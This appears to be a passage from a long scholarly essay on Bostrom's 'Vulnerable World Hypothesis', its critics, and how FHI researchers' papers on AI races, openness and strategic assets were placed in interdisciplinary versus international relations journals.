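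| 2b | A great many actors have incentives to do slight damage that adds up to devastation | Global warming reaches 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C |

For type 1, greater destructiveness can make up for greater difficulty. If making a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year, most cities would probably survive, but if the same team could make a sufficiently deadly disease, releasing it once could kill billions.

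Type 0 covers bad luck that better coordination would not have prevented. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. If scientists had made a similar mistake when calculating whether the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, everyone could have died.

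If the Manhattan Project scientists had known of a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and gone ahead because they feared a German bomb, Bostrom would classify the case as type 2a, since rivalry would have caused the disaster. He puts a race to superintelligence in the same category, citing Armstrong and colleagues' race model. That comparison is the article's clearest connection to *Superintelligence*, but it appears only in an endnote.

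### The safe first strike

The main example of type 2a comes from nuclear strategy. By the mid-1960s, either superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Strategists widely believe that this "second-strike capability" made the Cold War more stable. Before then, American war plans leaned more towards attacking first in a crisis.

Missile submarines were especially important because an attacker was unlikely to find them all. The alternatives had drawbacks. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and increased the risk of accidents. Hardened missile silos could protect a country's weapons, but enough missiles could also threaten the other side with a first strike.

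Bostrom then imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track, missile launches are hard to detect, and one nuclear explosion can destroy other nuclear weapons over a much larger area than it can in ours. In that world, the side that attacks first survives almost unharmed, or thinks it will, and the other is destroyed.

The article contains no formal model, but a simple one shows how dangerous this would be. Suppose a state values peace at 1, suffering a surprise attack at 0 and carrying one out at 0.8. If it waits, its expected payoff is 1 − p, where p is the chance that its rival attacks, so attacking is better whenever p is above 20%. The rival can make the same calculation, so each side also has to worry about how frightened the other is. If both can retaliate, attacking first is worth close to 0, so it is better than waiting only when the rival is almost certain to attack.

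In this version, peace can last if the two states trust each other enough. Bostrom similarly says that the situation would be much less alarming if the states felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. But if an attack were worth 1.2, because it brought valuable land or resources, each state would attack even if certain that the other was peaceful.

Bostrom acknowledges that some international relations scholars think the economic benefits of conquest have fallen, which would make the scenario less likely. He also cites evidence that parts of it are not far-fetched. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that the United States had once been able to locate Soviet missile submarines. A 2017 article by Lieber and Press in *International Security* argued that better sensors, data processing and other advances were making nuclear arsenals easier to attack.

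He is more careful about how close the Cold War came to disaster. One estimate put the chance of avoiding nuclear war below 50%. But he notes that Waltz and John Mueller, another prominent security scholar, considered the risk consistently low.

Unlike a decisive strategic advantage, the safe first strike could give either side the upper hand, depending on who moves first. This makes it more dangerous in one respect, because a country that will lose its chance if the other attacks has to decide quickly, while a country with a secure lead can wait.

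### Policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He thinks stopping technological development altogether would be unrealistic and itself a catastrophe, but he favours *differential technological development*, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones.

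Changing motives would not help much with type 1. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would reduce the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or thousands to cause devastation. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere across four orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, halving the supply of attackers brings it below the number needed in only about 7.5% of cases (log₁₀ 2 divided by 4).

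Preventive policing would have to be extremely thorough. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Bostrom acknowledges that he chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and alerts a human officer to suspicious activity. The officer can then send police or a drone.

He estimates that at $140 per person per year the system would cost less than 1% of world GDP. (Using the population and GDP figures in the policy paper, the cost is about 0.8% if GDP is adjusted for price differences between countries and 1.3% if it is not.)

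Surveillance would do little about type 2a, where governments are the danger. It might make treaties easier to verify, but it could also make states better at waging war by strengthening their control over their populations. Bostrom's remedy is global governance strong enough to enforce a ban on the dangerous technology. For some biological weapons, the world would need both surveillance and global governance, because a single state that refused to monitor its citizens could put everyone at risk.

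The argument returns to decisive advantage because, for the purposes of the hypothesis, global governance need not be democratic or come from a treaty. Bostrom says it would be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He does not say that this would be desirable overall, and a rival state might see the rise of such a superpower as the kind of threat that justifies striking first.

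He also argues against waiting until a black ball appears. The superpowers knew for decades that nuclear war could destroy them and still achieved only limited disarmament. If someone published an easy method of mass destruction online, governments might have hours or days to respond, far too little time to build a surveillance system.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not decide whether the world should adopt mass surveillance or stronger global governance. He counts the possibility of a black ball as one reason in favour and leaves most of the reasons against for others to weigh.

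### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He accepted that Bostrom had not claimed that the world was vulnerable. Many people in technology were saying that small groups could do more and more damage with germs, bombs, hacking and so on, but Hanson had never seen a data series showing such a trend.

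He later added a comment by Sandberg, who had compared the lethality of weapons throughout history. Lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors could do.

This is good evidence against a steady drift towards type 1, but much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery, which is what the urn metaphor describes. The lack of a trend before 1933 would not have shown whether nuclear bombs would be easy to make. However, this reply makes the hypothesis hard to test, because an urn with a black ball looks the same as one without until somebody draws the ball. The data are less reassuring about type 2a, since the enormous rise in lethality came from weapons that states built.

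Hanson also worried that extreme scenarios make a poor basis for policy, because for every unlikely disaster that stronger government could prevent, someone can imagine another that it would cause. Bostrom had said little about the downsides on the grounds that they were already well known. Hanson replied that anyone looking for new benefits of governance should also look for new dangers. The published article does mention some dangers, including despots who become impossible to overthrow and a world government that never allows any alternative, but it does not weigh them against the benefits, which leaves it seriously incomplete as an argument for building the Panopticon.

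### Could surveillance make things worse?

Bostrom quotes Sanchez, a critic of surveillance, who warned in 2013 that a system of cameras in homes could operate lawfully for years and then fall into the wrong hands. Bostrom answers that engineers could design the system so that several independent parties had to approve any use of it. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Both are possible, but he concedes that he has not shown how likely such safeguards are to work. A government with the power to monitor everyone might also be able to remove the safeguards.

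In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply accepted by *Global Policy*, Ćirković argues that a surveillance state could enlarge the "apocalyptic residual", the group of people it is supposed to stop, if totalitarian rule radicalises its subjects. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after suffering under the Cultural Revolution. Because of this risk, Ćirković recommends working against totalitarian movements and governments.

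The mechanism is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence of how common it is. By Bostrom's reasoning, even a large change in the number of such people would change the risk only modestly, and a working Panopticon might catch the extra ones anyway. The objection is stronger against a partial system, because its intrusions could radicalise people whom it is not thorough enough to stop.

Ćirković also proposes mapping possible technologies and how they depend on one another, so that researchers can identify black balls before drawing them. He complains that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random. The complaint is slightly unfair, because when Bostrom discusses differential technological development, he gives the balls different textures that offer clues to their colour.

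A map would make that policy much easier to carry out, but it could also show an attacker where to look. Szilárd faces this problem in the imaginary history because he cannot persuade other physicists to avoid the dangerous discovery without telling them what it is.

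## What Global Policy and AI & Society accepted

*AI & Society* published a six-page mathematical model with no data, and *Global Policy* published two long essays by Bostrom that rely mainly on concepts and thought experiments. Both journals used referees, but neither asked authors to contribute to international relations (IR) theory, and the referees do not seem to have insisted on citations to IR literature. Of the three papers, only "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" cites articles from core IR journals.

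### What Global Policy asked for

Global Policy's *Editorial Statement* (2014) sets out six subjects for the journal. The first is global risks and collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason to leave the effort to others. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" fits this subject very well. The other subjects are policy coordination between countries, ethical theories of global governance, the growing role of regional blocs, the shift from one dominant power to several, and new kinds of international institution. The editors also listed topics they wanted articles on, including nuclear non-proliferation, nanotechnology, bioethics and outer space, but did not list AI.

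The wording is probably older than 2014, because it refers to 25 European Union member states and the union had 28 by then. The aims were therefore probably in place before Bostrom's first article appeared there in 2013.

The editors expected most of what they accepted to come from economics, politics, law and international relations (IR). But they saw some distance between the journal and IR, and wrote that the pooling of policy regimes across borders "has little to do with conventional international relations". Robert Keohane and John Ikenberry, two of the best-known IR scholars, nonetheless endorsed the statement.

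In 2014 the journal accepted 8,000-word research articles, 4,000-word surveys of a subject, 1,500-word commentaries by policymakers, and reviews. Members of the editorial board peer-reviewed the scholarly articles.

Global Policy's current article types include "Policy Insights" and 1,000-word responses to earlier articles, but no longer include surveys. The limit for research articles is still 8,000 words, so it probably applied to Bostrom's papers too. If it did, the editors did not enforce it strictly. A full page of either article holds roughly 1,000 words. The text and notes of the openness article fill about 12 pages, and those of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" fill about 19, which is more than twice the limit.

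Both articles have a box of four "Policy Implications" under the abstract. The format suits a journal intended partly for officials, but it does not require authors to recommend anything. The first item in Bostrom's openness article is that the desirability of openness depends on complex trade-offs, which gives officials no course of action. Only the last item comes close to advice, in support of enough openness for outsiders to help with a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals.

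Bostrom is more specific in the box in his 2019 article, where he suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, licences for amateur biohackers, and a few closely monitored providers of synthetic DNA instead of DNA-synthesis machines that anyone can buy. He also advises using times of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes.

### What AI & Society asked for

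*AI & Society*'s undated *Notes for Reviewers* are unusually welcoming to speculative work. The journal looks for papers that take an "over the horizon" view of technology and society, and for papers that challenge orthodoxy. In 2013, papers on superintelligence clearly fit the first description.

Referees answer eight questions. Several are standard, such as whether the author reviews current research, understands the paper's theory and method, and draws clear conclusions. Another is whether the author has applied the method in a practical setting and analysed the results. Armstrong and colleagues had not, so if referees were already using these questions in 2015, they did not treat every one as a requirement. None of the questions is about a contribution to a single discipline. Referees then recommend acceptance, minor changes, major revision or rejection, and choose whether to sign the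 review.

AI & Society's description of itself has changed over time. In a version with statistics for 2023, the journal allows 10,000 words for main articles and 8,000 for its Open Forum, which also takes strategic ideas and critical reviews. Referees assess both. A separate section for students has a limit of 6,000 words. The Curmudgeon Corner is more informal. Its *Guidelines for contributors to the Curmudgeon Corner* call for about 1,000 passionate words without an abstract, and the editorial board reviews submissions itself.

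Some of the journal's 2023 policies would have suited FHI. The journal mentions existential risk among its concerns, though in connection with biotechnology, nanotechnology and neuroscience. It asks authors to acknowledge versions of a manuscript already on academic websites, so an earlier technical report does not prevent submission. Authors also propose reviewers. Superintelligence research was a small field in 2015, so a proposed reviewer might easily have known the authors and shared their assumptions. But there is no evidence that this happened with the race model, or that the policy existed then.

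In 2023, half of all submissions received a first decision within nine days. Referees rarely work that fast, so the editors presumably rejected many papers without sending them for review.

Standards for main articles may have risen since. Under a later description of AI & Society, research articles should be "empirically strong" as well as sound in theory and method. The race model has no empirical content, so it would now fit better in the Open Forum.

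### Two IR journals for comparison

*International Affairs*, the journal of the London think tank Chatham House, and *Review of International Studies*, the journal of the British International Studies Association, are core international relations journals. Their current guidelines may differ from those in place when FHI's researchers were choosing where to publish.

The *Author Guidelines* of *International Affairs* call for theoretically informed, methodologically rigorous articles that offer original insights into real-world problems and are accessible to both IR scholars and policymakers. The journal's editors therefore care about practical relevance as much as those of *Global Policy* do, but they also want theory and expect an article to matter to the wider field of IR. The openness article could arguably meet the demand for theory, since it is analytical and deals with a real problem.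 It would have more trouble showing that it matters to the wider field, because it never connects its argument to existing debates in IR.

The race model would have a different problem at *International Affairs*, which is unlikely to consider papers that rely heavily on statistical models and quantitative methods. A game-theory paper is not statistical, but its equations would be no easier for a policymaker to read. Other core journals do publish equations. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, for example, published the later race model by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

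Length is a simpler obstacle. *International Affairs* requires between 7,000 and 9,000 words, including footnotes, and automatically rejects anything outside that range. As printed, all three FHI papers would be rejected, the race model because it is too short and Bostrom's two because they are too long. Length only weakly explains where the papers ended up, since authors routinely cut or expand a manuscript to suit a journal. Still, cutting "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" by half would have removed much of the typology or much of the discussion of remedies.

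Under the *Aims and Scope* of *Review of International Studies*, an article may follow from the author's earlier publications but must not "recycle" parts of them, and its research, argument and writing must all be new. This may rule out an article already released as a technical report, depending on whether the editors count the report as published. FHI gave its reports numbers and recommended citations, which makes them look more like publications than ordinary drafts do.

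### From report to article

All three papers were public before a journal printed them.

| Paper | First public version | Journal stages | Printed | Length in print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Racing to the Precipice" | October 2013 | Online August 2015 | May 2016 | 6 pages |
| "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development" | 2016 | Accepted November 2016, online February 2017 | May 2017 | 14 pages |
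| "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" | 2018 | Not known | November 2019 | 22 pages |

The race model took longest, with the article appearing online 22 months after the report. FHI did not produce it alone, as MIRI says Carl Shulman contributed to it while he was a MIRI research fellow.

The openness paper went from report to acceptance much faster, within 2016. Bostrom last checked several of his web sources on 8 November, 17 days before the acceptance, which would fit a final revision for the referees. He checked others on 6 January 2017, so he was still editing the references after the acceptance.

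Review probably did not change the paper's main conclusions, since the abstract on Bostrom's FHI page is almost word for word the one the journal printed. The body may have changed more. Bostrom thanks 21 people for comments or help, including Allan Dafoe and the three founders of DeepMind, so the paper had plenty of informal criticism, much of it from people who worked on AI. He does not mention any anonymous referees, but many authors leave them out, so the omission does not suggest that the journal skipped review.

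The journal corrected the article on 2 August 2019 to add a grant from the European Research Council, which probably explains why the footer pairs volume 8 with the year 2019.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" contains details from both 2018 and 2019. Bostrom writes that 73 years have passed since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which was true in 2018, but he was still checking his web sources on 31 July 2019, about three months before the issue appeared.

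These dates do not show whether another journal rejected a paper first. Published articles normally carry no record of earlier submissions, and journals do not publish lists of the papers they reject. The 22 months before the race model appeared online could have included a rejection, a slow review, or a year when its authors set it aside. The openness paper was accepted quickly, but there was still time for another journal to have rejected it first.

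### What the papers cite

A paper's reference list is indirect evidence of what its referees accepted. If a journal publishes a paper that cites no international relations scholarship, either the referees did not ask for any or the editors did not insist on it.

The 2013 report by Armstrong and colleagues has only seven references, two of them by one or more of its own authors. The others are I. J. Good's 1965 essay on ultraintelligent machines, a philosophical article by David Chalmers, and three works on why advanced AI might be dangerous. The report calls its subject an arms race but cites nothing about arms races or game theory.

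The journal version has 20 references, none of them an article from a core IR journal. The new ones include work by Garrett Hardin, the ecologist known for "the tragedy of the commons", and Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, as well as data on laboratory accidents. They connect the model to older worries about shared resources, nuclear war and real safety failures. The referees may have prompted the additions, since the notes for reviewers include a question about whether a paper has adequate references, but the authors also had nearly two years to think of them on their own.

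The openness article cites 56 works, and nearly half are about economics or innovation. These include articles from the *American Economic Review*, *The Economic Journal* and *Management Science* on why companies invest in research and why programmers work without pay. The rest are mostly philosophy, law, the sociology of science and earlier work by Bostrom and his colleagues. They also include a master's thesis, two posts from a blog called Global Guerrillas, and a 1994 article from the futurist magazine *Extropy*.

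That list suits the first half of the article, which covers how openness affects research spending. It is less suitable for the second half, where Bostrom discusses races, the balance between attack and defence, and whether the world should have a single highest authority. IR scholars had written about all of these subjects for decades, but he cites no core IR journal on any of them. A referee at such a journal would almost certainly have objected. *Global Policy* evidently considered the article good enough without such citations, perhaps because Bostrom presented it as a preliminary look at a question that no academic work he knew of had directly addressed.

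By contrast, the 74 references in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" include two articles from *International Security*, one from the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, and one on American naval intelligence from the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, which belongs in the core on a broad reading. Bostrom also cites Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, the long debate between Scott Sagan and Kenneth Waltz over the spread of nuclear weapons, and articles from two general political science journals.

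Most of this literature bears on the safe first strike. Of the three articles from core journals, two concern the benefits of conquest and one, by Lieber and Press, concerns the growing vulnerability of nuclear arsenals. Bostrom uses them as evidence on particular points, much as he uses other works in the list by biologists on evolutionary dead ends and a mathematical model of a zombie outbreak. He says he is contributing a set of concepts for thinking about humanity's long-term situation, and he does not try to settle a dispute between IR theorists.

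The difference between his two articles probably comes more from their subjects than from the journal. *Global Policy* accepted one with almost no political science and, less than three years later, one with a fair amount. Its referees seem to have let him use whatever literature his examples needed.

### Similar work in the two journals

Bostrom's first article in *Global Policy*, "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), is a 17-page work of moral philosophy in the journal's fourth volume. The editors had accepted this argument about the survival of humanity before he submitted the openness paper.

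IR scholars also published on AI in *Global Policy*. Haner and Garcia (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, surveyed the development of autonomous weapons in the issue before "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". They meant an arms race in the ordinary sense, with states competing to build weapons, and named the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and the European Union as the top competitors. They warned that the weapons could help terrorists and authoritarian rulers and undermine the "democratic peace", the IR finding that democracies rarely fight one another.

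According to a Spanish summary of the article, Garcia had a doctorate in international relations and international law, and Haner was a doctoral candidate in political science specialising in international relations and security. A paper on AI appearing in *Global Policy* therefore doesn't imply that its authors were unfamiliar with international relations. The article is seven pages long, a third of the length of Bostrom's, and focuses more on present trends.

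A year later, the journal published *Fragmentation and the Future* (2020), the closest that work from FHI's circle came there to conventional international relations research. Cihon, Maas and Kemp asked whether one central organisation should govern AI internationally or whether many separate bodies should share the work. For evidence, they used the history of international regimes (the rules and institutions through which states manage a subject) in the environment, trade and security.

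They found that a central body would be more efficient and have more political power. It might also deter "forum shopping", in which a state takes its case to whichever institution is most likely to favour it. But the organisation could be slow and brittle, and strict rules might discourage states from joining. Other effects would depend on the design. Other scholars can check this comparative argument by examining the same past cases, which is hard to do for an argument about future inventions.

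The article grew out of a conference paper, *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which lists Cihon and Maas at GovAI, then part of FHI. Maas was also at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, and Luke Kemp was at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The two abstracts are similar enough that editors with a strict rule against recycling might have questioned the overlap. *Global Policy* published the article within the year.

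*AI & Society* also accepted related work from outside FHI. Seth Baum's "On the Promotion of Safe and Socially Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2017) considers how to get AI researchers to build safer systems, either through outside rules and incentives or by changing what the researchers want to do. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger's "Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence" (2020) sorts possible catastrophes by how capable the AI is.

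Between them, the two journals accepted formal models, moral philosophy, imaginary histories, classifications of risk, a survey of weapons programmes and lessons from past treaties. Bostrom's articles and the race model all concern a technology that did not yet exist, so there were no direct observations to test them against. The referees must have judged such papers mainly on whether the reasoning was coherent and the question worth asking.

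## Articles by institute researchers in security studies journals

Some of FHI's strategic work appeared in IR journals. Allan Dafoe co-wrote two articles for security studies journals, but neither is about superintelligence. The institute's papers on that subject appeared elsewhere.

### When both sides spend more

In security studies, the *offence-defence balance* is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that when attack is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and are more inclined to strike first. Scholars have usually treated the balance as a fixed feature of an era's technology. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how it changes when attacker and defender both invest more.

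One standard definition expresses the offense-defense balance as a ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. That implies $6 million would beat $2 million, which need not be true. A wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a wall along all of it, because the attacker can go around it. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany took advantage of the gap.

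The article's clearest worked case concerns *zero-days*, which are software vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a system has N vulnerabilities and the two sides search for them independently. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds and fixes D. The defender has missed any given one with probability (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to hold

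A × (N − D)/N

zero-days, provided that neither side's effort exceeds N.

The second case is an invasion along a front with ten possible points of attack. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker fills as many points as it can, but only one unit of troops can usefully fight at each. The attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The table uses both formulas, with ten vulnerabilities in the cyber case.

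| Units invested by each side | Zero-days the attacker expects to hold | Units of troops that break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, growth in investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While investment is low, the defender leaves many gaps, and a stronger attacker can exploit more of them. Once investment is high enough, the defender covers nearly everything, and a stronger attacker finds few gaps left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

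They illustrate it with the Normandy landings. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so German forces had to guard many beaches, and the Allies were already running out of room on one of the beaches where they landed. With far larger armies on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible beach more easily. With far smaller ones, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve their aims. These examples help explain the model, but they can't test it because they are guesses, though reasonable ones, about battles that never happened.

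The pattern depends on the defender eventually being able to cover every gap. Missile defence probably fails this condition, because interceptors packed closely enough to form a wall round a ship would get in one another's way. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its target, on average two missiles get through when ten face ten interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 face 100, so equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a large enough defensive swarm might fill the airspace, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this far from certain.

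AI matters to the argument because it could let both sides do much more of what they already do. On this model, better tools for finding vulnerabilities would help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. If both sides found the same vulnerabilities with these tools, defenders would benefit sooner.

The long run may be further off than the table suggests. When each side has found nine of the ten vulnerabilities, the attacker still has a 90% chance of having found the one the defender missed, the same as when each side had found only one. An attacker who needs only one way in therefore loses little until the defender has found almost everything. The simple model also leaves out new vulnerabilities, which keep appearing in real software.

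Garfinkel and Dafoe do not say whether any of this makes war more likely, and they do not address the dispute among scholars about whether easier attack is always destabilising.

### What makes an asset strategic

Governments often call a technology strategic when they want to protect or subsidise it, and seldom say what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a test, which *Security Studies* published in 2021:

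strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

*Importance* is an asset's economic or military value. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers, so firms or branches of the military acting alone will handle the asset badly. *Nationalisation* here means the extent to which the externality favours one country over its rivals, not state ownership.

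Because the formula multiplies the three factors, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Infantry need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so national leaders don't need to give them special attention. A new brewing technique might give its inventor a lasting lead, but beer hardly affects national power. Basic science has large benefits that its funders cannot keep to themselves, but rival countries benefit too because they can read the same publications.

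Ding and Dafoe describe three kinds of externality that can make an asset strategic.

- *Cumulative*: early entrants gain advantages that are hard for others to overcome. Chinese firms still trailed the leading makers of aircraft engines despite government support, because research is expensive and experience counts for a lot.
- *Infrastructure*: the asset improves many other activities, so no single user has enough reason to pay for it. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not share it with the air force. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them and no fighters took off.
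- *Dependency*: a country relies on a few suppliers that an enemy or a disaster could cut off. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80% of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives and could not import through the British blockade.

Oil fits all three. The three can also conflict, as they did when Winston Churchill had to decide whether to switch the British navy from coal to oil. Oil would make the ships faster and extend their range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import its oil from distant countries.

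The main historical case is the technological rivalry between the United States and Japan in the 1980s and 1990s, when American officials and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe look for assets that the Americans wrongly labelled strategic and strategic assets they overlooked.

The United States made the first mistake in 1986, for example, when it negotiated limits on imports of machine tools in general, including standard models that many countries made. The limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain, who were reducing American dependence on Japan. Officials also worried about a trade deficit in "high-tech" industries, a category that included makers of scales and cash registers. When analysts counted high-tech products instead of whole industries, they found a surplus of $3.5 billion for 1985 to 1988 instead of a deficit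 of $17 billion.

Rayon is an example of the second. In November 1988 the clothing company Avtex announced it was closing, and the military discovered that Avtex was the only producer of a fibre it needed for missiles and rockets. The military also neglected software as infrastructure. Its weapons systems used 400 programming languages and variations, and when the Pentagon held a conference to agree on a standard, the air force sent nobody.

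Ding and Dafoe call the case a "crucial test", but acknowledge that it cannot prove that countries gain power by identifying strategic assets correctly. Japan's economic troubles ended the long-term danger in machine tools, whatever American officials had thought. Hindsight bias is also a risk, since nobody scored these technologies in 1986. The overlooked cases are better evidence than the mislabelled ones, because governments use the word "strategic" so freely that mislabelled cases are easy to find.

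All three logics apply to AI, but Ding and Dafoe consider infrastructure the most important. They compare AI to electricity, which raised productivity only after decades of complementary inventions and changes in how factories worked. On this view, a country's success depends heavily on how widely it can use AI. A lead in military AI may be hard to keep where applications build on open civilian research, but easier where AI is one part of a complex weapon.

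They think policymakers pay too much attention to dependency, especially in computer chips. American firms had about half the world market for chipmaking machines, so export controls gave Washington leverage over China. But the controls also risked sending Chinese customers to European and Japanese firms, which would weaken the American industry's lead.

This ordering assumes that AI will spread at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. If AI instead went from human-level ability to far beyond it within months, as Bostrom thought possible in *Superintelligence*, no country would have decades to reorganise its factories, and the cumulative advantages of being first would matter most.

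### Comparison with the earlier papers

The table compares the two articles with the race model, the openness paper and "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

| | Race model | Openness | Vulnerable world | Garfinkel and Dafoe | Ding and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | An undated future race | The near future up to superintelligence | Indefinite | Present trends, extended | Since about 1850, plus coming decades |
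| Superintelligence | Assumes a powerful AI that could cause disaster | Central | A minor example | Not assumed | Not assumed |
| Historical evidence | Almost none | Mostly economic research | Cold War episodes and imaginary history | Brief wartime examples | One long case and several short ones |
| IR theory | None | None | Individual findings as evidence | Revises offence-defence theory | Revises the debate on strategic goods |
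| Authors' training | Philosophy (Bostrom) | Philosophy | Philosophy | Political science (Dafoe) | Political science (Dafoe) and IR (Ding) |

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is the most informative comparison. It does not depend on superintelligence, uses Cold War history, and cites core IR journals, but it appeared in *Global Policy*. The two security studies articles differ from it mainly in who wrote them and how they use IR theory. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that definitions by well-known scholars contain a hidden assumption. Ding and Dafoe sort earlier writing on strategic goods into three camps and explain what each one missed. The race model in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* was also presented as a correction to existing IR literature.

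Neither article cites the race model, the openness paper or "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". The last omission means little for Garfinkel and Dafoe, whose article came out before the final version of Bostrom's. The other omissions are more striking. Ding and Dafoe's point about open research and military leads is close to Bostrom's argument that openness brings competitors closer together, so a reference would have been natural.

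The articles cite other work from the institute. Garfinkel and Dafoe refer to a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI that FHI helped to produce, and Ding and Dafoe quote Dafoe's research agenda. Dafoe knew of the earlier papers, since he cites both the race model and the openness paper in that agenda.

### What Dafoe asked of IR scholars

Dafoe began a 2017 talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston by discussing war. Small wars are by far the most common, but the Second World War caused most of the battle deaths of the previous 70 years or so. Some of his colleagues thought that wars between great powers were over. He replied that the probability of another was small but not zero, and that a future war could kill far more people than any so far. He argued that scholars who want to prevent the most harm should therefore study the worst wars, including kinds that have never happened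 and for which no data exist.

He applied the same reasoning to AI. He wanted research on what an AI race would look like, how AI might affect the balance of power and crisis stability, how countries without large AI companies would respond, and who should decide when to deploy a superintelligence.

Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, listed many questions on these subjects and used some of them to test the institute's own ideas. Armstrong and colleagues had found that a race between well-informed teams is most dangerous when it is close. Dafoe asked whether this finding was robust, and pointed to an economic model in which competition is most intense when the competitors are far apart. He also asked when governments would take control of AI research, which states might form coalitions, and what scholars could learn from the failure of the Baruch plan and the success of the 1972 treaty limiting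 missile defences.

He suggested that states are more likely to agree on AI if

- they see great danger in failing to agree,
- they already trust one another,
- they know what compliance would consist of,
- they can check it quickly and publicly,
- a state that keeps its word loses little if another cheats, and
- nobody has much incentive to cheat in any case.

He thought AI looked worse than other subjects on the last four and possibly better on the first two. He based this partly on his view that relations between China and the West were more cooperative than in earlier arms races, which has become less plausible since.

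Dafoe also described four possible international bodies. The weakest would set safety standards. A second would also check compliance and authorise sanctions, and a third could enforce the rules itself. The strongest would control the dangerous technology directly, as the Baruch Plan had proposed for uranium. Arms control scholars commonly study such arrangements, though some of the technology here was hypothetical.

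Dafoe presented the agenda to IR scholars in person. Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018) lists his talk at the university's IR Research Colloquium on 18 October 2018. *Governing the AI Revolution*, an announcement for a seminar at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), calls for "the full body of social science and policy expertise". The *Journal of International Affairs* also interviewed him about the subject, but the interview is not a refereed article.

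### Why the papers went where they did

No author has publicly explained the choice of journal for any of these papers. The most relevant statement is Dafoe's remark in the 2017 talk that political science doctoral students did not think his subject was crazy, but that "the discipline doesn't entirely support work on the future". When he spoke at Yale, someone asked how he would be empirical about it, and he answered that data on the future are hard to get, "but we try".

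Everything else is inferred from dates, authors and contents. Publication speed explains little about the choice of journal, because the interdisciplinary journals were not reliably faster. *Global Policy* accepted the openness paper quickly, but *AI & Society* was slow to publish the race model. Garfinkel and Dafoe had a draft of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) by August 2018. FHI's copy of the manuscript is dated 21 May 2019, and the article went online three months later. Ding and Dafoe posted their paper in January 2020, and it appeared in print in 2021. An author in a hurry could also release a working paper, whichever journal they chose.

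Open access is no better an explanation, because researchers could publish in a security studies journal without putting their work behind a paywall. The *Journal of Strategic Studies* made Garfinkel and Dafoe's article free to read, and free copies of the institute's other papers were available on its website or Bostrom's.

The authors' disciplines fit the pattern much better. Dafoe was a political scientist, and Ding was a doctoral candidate in Oxford's politics and IR department. They knew which debates a security studies journal would expect them to join, and publishing there would help Ding's career more than an essay in *Global Policy* would. But Dafoe is an author of both exceptions, so the evidence comes largely from one person's choices. When he wrote about superintelligence with Bostrom and Flynn, the paper became a chapter in an edited book. This suggests the subject mattered as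 well as the author, although Bostrom was first author and may have chosen the outlet.

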